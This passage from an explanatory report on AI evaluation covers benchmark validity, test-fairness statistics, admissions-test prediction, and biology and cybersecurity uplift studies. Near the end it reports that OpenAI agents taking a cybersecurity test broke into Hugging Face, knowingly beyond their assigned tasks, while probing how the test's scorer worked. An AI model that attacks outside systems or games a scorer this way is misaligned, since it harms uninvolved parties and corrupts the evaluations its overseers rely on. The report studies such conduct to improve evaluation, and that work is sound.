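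Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, but their rankings often matched those of knowledge benchmarks just as closely. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. Some pairs did not agree at all, and in others, models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated kinds of behaviour, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

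Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Reading a test aloud raises a similar problem, because a pupil's score may depend on how the pupil receives the questions as well as on their content.

BBQ is labeled a benchmark of social bias, but its scores can also reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

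Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase as children grow. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so benchmarks of separate abilities could rank them in much the same order. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability.

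Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a language model's abilities from its size, using scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and following logical arguments. In an ordinary factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* lets size influence each ability and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, so that scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale. With this model, Kearns found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

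The curve seems to account for most of the difference. A version with the curve but without model size split the variation in almost the same way, at 41% and 37%. Adding size improved two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. When Kearns predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the new model's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The approach is promising, but the results do not yet show that these factors are abilities that carry over to new tasks.

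### The audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited a single benchmark, HarmBench, in more detail, analysing the results of 81 models on 398 prompts. HarmBench's prompts try to get a model to do something harmful, and people may read a high score as a strong tendency to refuse. Half the prompts ask for something harmful directly, a quarter put the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

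They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. A model with a separate ability for each type of prompt gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 77%, compared with 72% for the best model with a single ability. Copyright prompts stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it. Without those prompts, separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved the predictions, but by less.

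Combining different types of prompt into one score can also create DIF. If two developers' models have equal totals, but one developer's models do better on copyright prompts and the other's do better on direct requests, matching them on the total will make many prompts seem to favour one developer or the other. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on the overall score, 13 prompts showed DIF. When they matched on a separate score for each type of prompt, only one did.

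The narrower comparison may also have hidden real differences. If one developer's models are worse at refusing a whole type of request, their score for that type will be lower, and matching models on that score will remove the difference. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike.

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) also argue against a single safety score in a broader analysis, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks and found three broad dimensions, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. HarmBench tended to rank models in the opposite order from a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, so averaging the two scores would partly cancel out what each one measures.

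### Related models and shared flaws

These methods work best with many independent test-takers, and AI models are neither numerous nor independent. Zeinfeld and colleagues had 120 sets of chatbot answers, but only six chatbots. A standard formula estimates how many independent test-takers such a sample is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sets of answers, m is the number from each chatbot, and r is the correlation between runs of the same chatbot. If r were 0.8, the 120 sets would be equivalent to 120 ÷ 16.2, or about seven, independent test-takers.

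Larger collections have a milder form of the problem. Kearns's 4,395 models came from a leaderboard with only 64 architectures. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. Desai and colleagues partly allowed for this by calculating their margins of error from whole families of models instead of treating each model as independent.

The population that the models represent is also unclear. A random sample of ninth-graders can represent all ninth-graders in a country, but a set of AI models depends on what developers have released and what researchers can afford to run. A question's difficulty may change with the next generation of models. However, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the estimated difficulty of questions in MMLU-Pro changed little when researchers removed each developer's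 models in turn from a pool of 122 models.

The second problem is that DIF analysis matches test-takers by their scores on the test itself, and a larger sample would not solve this. If most of the questions share a flaw, the matching will be wrong. Suppose a science test has 100 questions, and 90 of them have clues in the answer options. A model that could answer half the questions without clues gets 75% of those 90 right and 50% of the other ten, for a total of 72.5%. The analysis will compare it with people who also score 72.5% but don't use the clues.

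| Questions | Model | People with the same total | Odds ratio (people ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with clues | 75% | 72.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 without clues | 50% | 72.5% | 2.6 |

The analysis passes the 90 faulty questions and flags the ten sound ones as unfair to the model. The same would happen if small print made nearly every question harder for students with poor sight. Researchers often remove the flagged questions and repeat the analysis, but here that would remove the only sound questions.

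The evaluator instead needs some *anchor* questions that other evidence has shown to be sound, such as questions that models can't answer from the options alone. If the evaluator used the ten sound questions for matching, they would compare the model with people who know half the material. These people would get about 50% of the other 90 questions right, while the model would get 75%, so the analysis would flag the faulty questions.

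### Releasing results for individual questions

Most of these analyses require a record of how each model did on each question, not just a benchmark's total scores. Evaluators produce this record in every test but often don't publish it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should routinely release it, along with the questions, the test conditions and the models' responses. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

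One example from the archive is a test of basic deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The reasoning is the same whichever animal is the answer, so factor analysis should not group the questions by answer. But nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group and all those with the answer "sheep" into another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, a fault that total scores would have hidden.

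Item statistics can also mislead people cleaning up a benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that common screening methods assume a test measures one thing. If a mathematics benchmark has 95 algebra questions and five geometry questions, the geometry questions may look faulty because results on them correlate weakly with results on the rest. Removing them would make the benchmark more consistent, but it would no longer test geometry.

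The main objection to releasing the data is that published questions may end up in later models' training data. The paper on item-level releases argues that a public record also helps developers filter out those questions and outsiders detect leaks. The paper accepts that evaluators may keep some questions private, restrict access to approved researchers, or wait before publishing. Evaluators could also number the questions and publish only which ones each model got right. Outsiders could then run factor analyses and look for DIF between developers, although they would need to see the questions to explain what they found.

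Publishing the data also means converting the records to a common format, checking them and paying for storage, though evaluators don't have to run the models again. Without a shared archive, each research group has to collect much of the same data itself. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced AI chips, and have released their results so that the developer of a new benchmark can compare it with existing ones with much less computing.

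## Comparing scores with performance outside the test

Statistics on individual questions use only data from the test itself, so they can miss a flaw that nearly all the questions share. Examiners can get outside evidence by checking whether people who scored well later do well at whatever the test is meant to predict. Psychometricians call this later performance the *criterion*. It might be first-year grades for an admissions test, and it would be success at the real task for an AI benchmark.

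### How a score can overpredict

A law school can forecast grades with a *regression line*, the straight line that best relates past students' admissions scores to the grades they went on to earn. Suppose the line for students who took the admissions test under standard conditions is

predicted grade average = 0.04 × score − 3.2

where 4 is the top grade. A student with a score of 160 should then average 3.2. If students who scored 160 with extra time average only 3.0, the test *overpredicts* their grades by 0.2. The line gives 3.0 for a score of 155, so these students did about as well as standard-time students who scored five points lower.

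The gap could mean that extra time added five undeserved points, or that 160 was an accurate score and something at law school held the students back. A regression can show that the forecast is too high, but not which explanation is correct.

### Law school admissions

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the LSAT, an American admissions test scored from 120 to 180. LSAC's *Predictive Validity of Accommodated LSAT Scores* covers 537 classes that entered 178 law schools between 2007 and 2011. The researchers predicted students' first-year grades separately from LSAT scores, from undergraduate grades, and from an index combining the two.

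All three predictions tended to be too high for students who had taken the LSAT with extra time, but worked relatively well for students whose accommodations did not involve timing. This suggests that the problem is specific to extra time, or to the students who get it, rather than common to accommodations in general.

The result for undergraduate grades is the most informative because the LSAT's time limit cannot have affected them. Students earn those grades over several years, often from essays and coursework as well as exams. Some students may also have had extra time in college exams, which could have inflated their grades. Still, if two such different measures both overpredict performance in law school, part of the shortfall probably comes from the students' circumstances or from law school itself.

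LSAC warns that these results describe groups. An individual's extra-time score may predict a lower performance than that person achieves, so a school that took a few points off every such score would treat some applicants unfairly.

The group receiving accommodations has also changed since 2011. LSAC's *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance* reports that approved requests rose from 729 in 2012–2013 to 3,000 in 2016–2017, after a legal settlement changed the rules. From December 2015, anyone granted extra time got at least 50% more. Overprediction could now be larger or smaller than it was for the earlier classes.

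In 18 of the 20 test sittings in this second study, candidates with extra time had a higher average score than candidates without accommodations. People who first took the test in standard time and then switched to extra time made very large gains. Extra time may have inflated their scores, or the standard time limit may have held them back. Candidates with accommodations other than extra time also had a higher average than those without accommodations in 12 of the 20 sittings, so some of the difference probably reflects who applies for accommodations.

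TaxProf Blog's *Muller: Time Accommodations and the Predictive Value of LSAT Scores* excerpts a discussion by Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame. Muller says that candidates with extra time score about four to five points higher, and that granted requests for extra time rose from about 6,000 in 2018–2019 to about 15,000 in 2022–2023. He finds the data hard to reconcile with the idea that extra time gives students an advantage in law school, since these students do worse there than their scores predict. He tentatively suggests that the conditions of the LSAT may not match those of legal education.

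An older article by the legal scholar William Henderson suggests one way this could happen. Psychometricians generally regard reasoning and test-taking speed as separate abilities, but Henderson argues that speed may affect scores on both the LSAT and timed law school exams. If so, speed would help the LSAT predict grades. A score earned with extra time would depend less on speed, so it would overpredict the grades of slow workers who had to take law exams under time limits. Whether that is a fault in the LSAT or in the law exams depends on whether lawyers need to work that fast.

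### Medical school admissions

In a 2015 *JAMA* study of the MCAT, the American medical school admission test, Searcy and colleagues followed students who had entered medical school between 2000 and 2004. Of these, 76,262 had standard-time scores and 449 had extra-time scores. According to Healio's *Extra time on MCATs linked to lower odds of passing USMLE* (2015), just over half of the extra-time group had 50% more time, and more than three-quarters had what the study classed as mental rather than physical impairments.

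The outcomes were graduation and first-attempt passes in the exams that doctors need for a licence.

| Outcome | Standard time | Extra time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed Step 1, a written exam | 94.0% | 82.1% | 11.9 |
| Passed the written part of Step 2 | 95.4% | 85.5% | 9.9 |
| Passed the clinical skills part of Step 2 | 97.0% | 92.0% | 5.0 |
| Graduated within four years | 86.1% | 67.2% | 18.9 |
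| Graduated within eight years | 96.5% | 88.4% | 8.1 |

The gaps remained when Searcy and colleagues compared students with similar MCAT scores and undergraduate grades, so the MCAT overpredicted how well extra-time students would do. But more than half of the graduation gap had closed by the eighth year. Many extra-time students qualified, but took longer. A school that mainly wants to know who will become a doctor should therefore give more weight to the eight-year figure.

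Admissions offices seem to have treated the two kinds of score alike. For entry in 2011–2013, schools accepted 44.5% of applicants with standard-time scores and 43.9% of those with extra-time scores.

### Why the extra-time students fell short

Inflated scores are one possible reason. If 50% more time was too much for some students, they would have scored higher than equally knowledgeable classmates and then done less well when the advantage ended.

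Weiner and colleagues think the licensing exams are more likely to be at fault. Searcy and colleagues had no data on whether students who got extra time on the MCAT also got it on the licensing exams. Weiner and colleagues cite a national survey, led by a member of their group, of student affairs officers at medical schools. The officers reported that the exam board refused over half of the students who had accommodations at medical school and applied for them on the licensing exams. Over a third of those refused then failed.

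Those figures mean that more than one applicant in six failed after a refusal (½ × ⅓). In the MCAT study, a similar share of the extra-time group, 17.9%, failed Step 1 at the first attempt. Refusals could therefore explain much of the gap. But the survey covers a later generation of students, and we don't know how many of those who failed would have passed with more time.

Poor support at medical school could have the same effect. Searcy and colleagues responded to their results by urging schools to examine their learning environments and support for disabled students. A student whose school never arranged accessible materials might learn less each term, and even an accurate MCAT score would then overpredict their performance.

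The students who had extra time may also have differed from their classmates in ways the MCAT does not measure. 2 Minute Medicine notes that they had similar MCAT scores but lower undergraduate grades. Searcy and colleagues adjusted for the grades but could not adjust for some other possible differences, such as an illness that interrupts a student's work every winter.

In *Examination of Medical College Admission Test Scores and US Medical Licensing Examination*, Purkiss, Plegue and colleagues (2021) matched 163 disabled medical students from 11 schools with nondisabled students who had the same MCAT scores. On Step 1, students with psychological, learning or attention disorders scored 13.3 points lower than their matches, and students with other disabilities scored 5.8 points lower. Each additional MCAT point was associated with about 2.2 more points on Step 1, so the larger gap is equivalent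 to about six MCAT points. This relationship was similar for disabled and nondisabled students, so the MCAT still helped to tell stronger from weaker students within each group. The study had no data on who had taken the MCAT with accommodations, so its results fit any of these explanations.

Chance is a poor explanation for the overprediction here. It can also produce overprediction when a group's average score is low, because a high scorer from that group is more likely than other high scorers to have been lucky. But the extra-time group averaged about the same as other students on the MCAT and, in LSAC's later figures, usually higher on the LSAT.

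Better records would help separate the remaining explanations. Researchers could compare students who had extra time on both the MCAT and the licensing exams with students who had it only on the MCAT. If only the second group fell short, inflated MCAT scores would be an unlikely cause. But extra time might have inflated both results for the first group, so researchers would also need an outcome that isn't a timed exam, such as supervisors' ratings of the students' work with patients.

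### Biology questions and laboratory work

People who read an expert-level benchmark score as a sign of expert-level ability are in effect using a regression line fitted to humans. A virologist who can work out on paper why an experiment failed has usually carried out many experiments, so virologists' test scores tend to rise with their laboratory skill. Because a language model can learn to answer the same questions from text alone, the regression line may overestimate its laboratory skill.

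The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 21.1% for human experts on the text-only questions and 52% for the AI model Beam, which tied for third among 13 models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities (METR, 2026).

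A model can't do physical work itself, so researchers test what people can do with its help. They call the improvement *uplift* and usually measure it by comparing these people with others who have only the internet.

The uplift is large on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of questions and computer-based problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without (4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. The exact multiple is uncertain because only ten people answered the written questions, and a few of them found some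 of the questions online.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with those without it. The probability of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would raise the figure to about 54%.

The evidence from laboratory work is less clear. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) summarises a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day exercise with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successes in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time.

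Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial by the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

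The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three, as did five in the other group. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast this result. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median forecast.

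| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate estimates. They overestimated how well novices would do, both with and without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

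Other results from the trial favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% and 62.5%), although people who keep attending may differ between the two groups. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

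*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined one of the core tasks. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work. In the original records, 56 of the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Many people had taken the main result to mean that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot convey, but some of the failures may instead have come from the choice of materials and method.

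The models had often given wrong advice about which materials to choose. So part of the disappointing result came from errors that a computer-based test could detect, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The 41% may be somewhat inflated, since people who chose the right materials may also have worked more carefully.

### How a trial can mislead

The Active Site trial is the best public evidence on laboratory uplift from the models of its time, but its main result cannot show that AI had no effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed even a large improvement. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result does count against a much bigger effect, such as the rise from 19%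 to 40% that they assumed when planning the trial.

Eight weeks is also a short time for people learning from scratch. The AI group had got further through most of the steps when the trial ended, and some of them might have finished with another month. Someone with a serious purpose would not have to stop after 39 sessions.

The participants were not skilled users of AI either. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People with some scientific training could ask better questions and notice bad advice, so results from beginners may understate how much they would gain. It is less clear that beginners would do better simply by using AI more. AISI reports that novices who interacted more with the model in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link. Neither comparison is an experiment,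 because people decide for themselves how much to ask.

The biggest problem is the age of the models. METR counts four new leading models released while the trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026. Developers will always have replaced the models in a trial this long by the time its results are published. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about a repeat with 2026 models, and the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish. The forecasters had good reason to be cautious after the first trial, but the models' advice has improved, which is a reason to expect a higher share.

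Some features of the trial, however, made success easier than it would be outside the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and used models without the usual safety filters. Somebody working alone would not have these advantages, so a high success rate in such a trial would not mean that the same share of people could carry out a whole project.

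METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, as an admissions office uses follow-up studies. Evaluators can run the benchmarks on every new model. Each trial would add a data point relating benchmark scores to laboratory results, and until the next trial evaluators could use that relationship to estimate a new model's likely uplift. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers at the University of Virginia have a $3.4 million grant to study how well benchmark scores track laboratory capability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

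### Contest problems and flaws in real software

Many cybersecurity tests are *capture-the-flag* problems, in which the test-taker breaks into a deliberately weak program or network to find a hidden piece of text. The test-taker knows that a weakness exists, and finding the text proves that the attack worked. Someone searching a real browser for flaws has neither advantage. Most of the code is sound, and a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless.

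AISI's December 2025 report found a clear gap between models' performance on single problems and on longer attacks. The best models solved half of the apprentice-level problems, and one had begun to solve problems that usually require ten years of human experience. On a simulated network with nine flags to find, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the other two. That gap closed quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since completed all of AISI's simulated attacks.

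For real software, the main evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in writing *exploits* (programs that use a flaw), about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The review also concluded that the model's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

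Reports of new flaws rose, but Anthropic launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software at the same time, so spending on the search rose too. If a company pays for ten times as much searching and finds eight times as many flaws, the total looks impressive even though each hour of searching finds slightly fewer. To measure the model's contribution, researchers could give an older model the same code and budget, and have people check the findings without knowing which model produced them.

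Early reports from users were mixed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found in May that people still had to direct the models and check their work. This limited what the models could do alone, but they could still have made experts much more capable. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported, a month after the release, that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider response had been overblown.

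One month without reported attacks is weak evidence about the models' abilities. Axios noted that companies and governments were then seeking access to such models to prepare for when attackers had similar ones. Few attackers could yet show what the models could do. Victims may also take months to discover a break-in and may never learn whether the intruder used AI.

### Working code and usable code

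The automatic tests in a programming benchmark usually check only whether the code works. In a real project, a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the software, also has to accept the change. Maintainers want code that others can read and fits the rest of the project. A change that copies 200 lines instead of calling a function the project already has could pass every test and still be rejected.

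Here too a forecast based on people may be too high. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from 100 attempted changes.

| Author | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Accepted, as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| AI model | 80 | 40 | 50% |

From the programmers' results alone, we would expect maintainers to accept 60 of the model's changes, so the tests overpredict by 20. Without the programmers' row, the model would seem to fall short by 40, because we would not be accounting for the human work that maintainers also reject. For a fair comparison, the maintainers should not know who wrote each change. They should also record how long each rejected change would take to fix, since adding a missing comment takes a minute but fixing a bad design may take a week.

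Automatic tests can also err the other way and reject correct programs, as some in SWE-bench Verified did.

Evaluators often summarise a model's software results as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. The Decoder reports that in early 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity horizons from eight months to 4.7, and that the next models beat even the faster trend.

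A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so we can't conclude that it could take over three or four days of someone's work unsupervised. If its chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real failures need not follow this pattern, but the horizon for dependable work will be shorter than 27 hours.

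A test that requires checkable answers can show that code works without showing that it is usable. METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that a program cannot easily score. A company that wants to forecast how a model will perform on its own projects can give the model a sample of past jobs, mix the results with work by its staff, and count how many of each its maintainers accept and how many hours they spend on corrections.

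## Deciding what a score shows about danger

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer then uses the score to help decide whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards or hold it back. Of the three kinds of claim people make about AI systems, the claim that a model can bring about a certain harm depends least on how the model works.

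### Which routes matter

Software testers have long used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, and no human expert would search for flaws this way by hand. The flaws it finds are still real, and an attacker can use them. If an AI model found flaws by an equally nonhuman method, the method would be no reason to worry less about the model.

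A score doesn't show that a model is dangerous if the model earned it through a shortcut that works only on the test. If a model passes a biosecurity exam by spotting clues in the answer options, its score doesn't show that it could help anyone in a laboratory, where there are no options to choose from.

A model that solves a task by a nonhuman method may be more or less dangerous than its score suggests. The method may fail where a human expert's would not, as with the addition method that fails on long numbers. But it might also avoid setting off defenders' alarms, which are designed around what human attackers do. Testing the model under more realistic conditions is therefore more sensible than marking its score down, which would account only for the first possibility.

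Some routes work in the real world only for certain attackers. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 5% of its attempts. If failed attempts go unnoticed, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the first failure locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 5%.

A low score supports a claim of safety only if nothing in the test kept the model from performing as well as it could. A small computing budget is one possible barrier. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a safety conference, lists evaluations run with a fraction of the compute used in real deployment as one of the field's weaknesses.

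Refusals can also make a score understate what a model knows. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and answers 20 of the other 30 correctly. It scores 20%, but it got two-thirds of the questions it attempted right. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get a success rate closer to 67%, unless the refused questions were harder. Refusing is a useful safeguard, and evaluators should measure it separately from what the model knows.

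| | Nothing in the test distorted the score | Something in the test distorted the score |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Evidence of danger, even if no person would use the model's route | A shortcut earned the marks, so the score says little about danger, and the model may or may not have the ability |
| Low score | Evidence of safety, for the tasks and conditions that the test covers | A barrier cost the model marks, so the score is little reassurance |

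### What a pass and a fail are worth

The effect of shortcuts and barriers is easier to see with numbers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 have a dangerous capability and 700 do not. An evaluator who knows nothing else about one of these models should put the chance that it is capable at 30%. The evaluator has a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and incapable ones pass 10% of the time.

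Of the 300 capable models, 270 pass, and so do 70 of the 700 incapable ones. A model that passes therefore has a 79% chance of being capable (270 ÷ 340). The other 30 capable models and 630 incapable ones fail, so a model that fails has a 4.5% chance of being capable (30 ÷ 660).

If shortcuts let half of the incapable models pass, 350 of them pass along with the 270 capable ones, and a model that passes has only a 44% chance of being capable. If the test instead has no shortcuts but has barriers that make half of the capable models fail, 150 capable models fail along with the 630 incapable ones, and the chance that a model that fails is capable rises to 19%.

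| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 79% | 4.5% |
| With shortcuts | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| With barriers | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| With both | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

Shortcuts mostly make a pass weaker evidence that the system has the ability being tested, and barriers mostly make a fail weaker evidence that it lacks that ability. With both, the test is useless, because the evaluator ends up with the same 30% estimate whether the system passes or fails.

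Nobody knows these rates for real tests of dangerous capabilities, but evaluators can estimate some of them. Running the test on old models that clearly lack the ability would show how often incapable models pass. To find out how often capable models fail, a developer could train a model in a harmless skill of similar difficulty and see whether the same procedure detects it.

### How the costs of error move the threshold

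The evaluator still has to decide how high the probability must be before the developer acts. Write *p* for the probability that a model is capable, *M* for the cost of missing a capable model, and *F* for the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards on a model that didn't need them. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A pass on the sound test (79%) then justifies safeguards, but a pass on the test with shortcuts (44%) doesn't, so it's important to know whether a test has shortcuts. Barriers don't change the decision, because 4.5% and 19% are both well under 50%.

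If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A pass now justifies safeguards whether or not the test has shortcuts. But the developer can release a model that failed the sound test (4.5%), and should not release one that failed the test with barriers (19%). The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the more effort an evaluator should put into looking for barriers.

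False alarms still do harm. A filter meant to stop weapons research may also block a vaccine researcher's questions, and delaying a release keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well. Developers may also stop taking alarms seriously if most of them are false. In the example with shortcuts, 350 of the 620 alarms are false.

The next table totals the errors across all 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10. It assumes that the developer adds safeguards to every model that passes and that the safeguards work.

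| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sound test | 70 | 30 | 370 |
| Follow the test with shortcuts | 350 | 30 | 650 |
| Follow the test with barriers | 70 | 150 | 1,570 |
| Skip the test and put safeguards on every model | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Shortcuts remove most of the benefit of testing, and a developer who trusts a test with barriers does much worse than one who never tests.

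For catastrophes, a miss might do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 0.1%. A single fail on the sound test leaves the probability at 4.5%, far above that threshold. Failing three independent tests of the same quality would bring it down to about 0.06%. If the tests aren't independent, for example because all three use the same small token budget, the second and third fails add very little evidence.

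### When the shortcut is the evidence

Cheating usually counts against a high test score, but it sometimes reveals more than the score would have. A chemistry student who breaks into the examiner's office to read the mark scheme has shown some skill at burglary, though the resulting score is no evidence that the student knows chemistry.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it seems the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

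Marks earned by tampering with a scorer would be worthless as a measure of the skill the test was designed for. The break-in itself is better evidence of dangerous capability than a high mark would have been, because cybersecurity tests are meant to stand in for attacks like this one, on a real company, Hugging Face, that had not agreed to be a target. It is also evidence about the agents' *propensities*, meaning what they tend to do unasked. METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Ordinary capability tests can't show such propensities, because the model is told to attack.

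We can't tell from the incident how often agents would behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so only a small share took part. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, which may have made cheating more likely than in ordinary work. The agents also did things together that none could have done alone, so the evidence concerns a large group of agents with a great deal of computing power. METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 full records but had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

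In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. That seems fair despite these limits, since one confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen.

Evaluators commonly discard attempts in which a model cheated, or count them as failures. Either is reasonable when calculating a score. But if nobody reads the discarded records, the evaluator could report a low cybersecurity score for a model that had shown considerable skill at breaking into computer systems. A report should give the attempts that involved cheating their own entry. For serious cases, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want an investigation to establish, including the conditions, the safeguards that were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.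 METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### How developers use the scores

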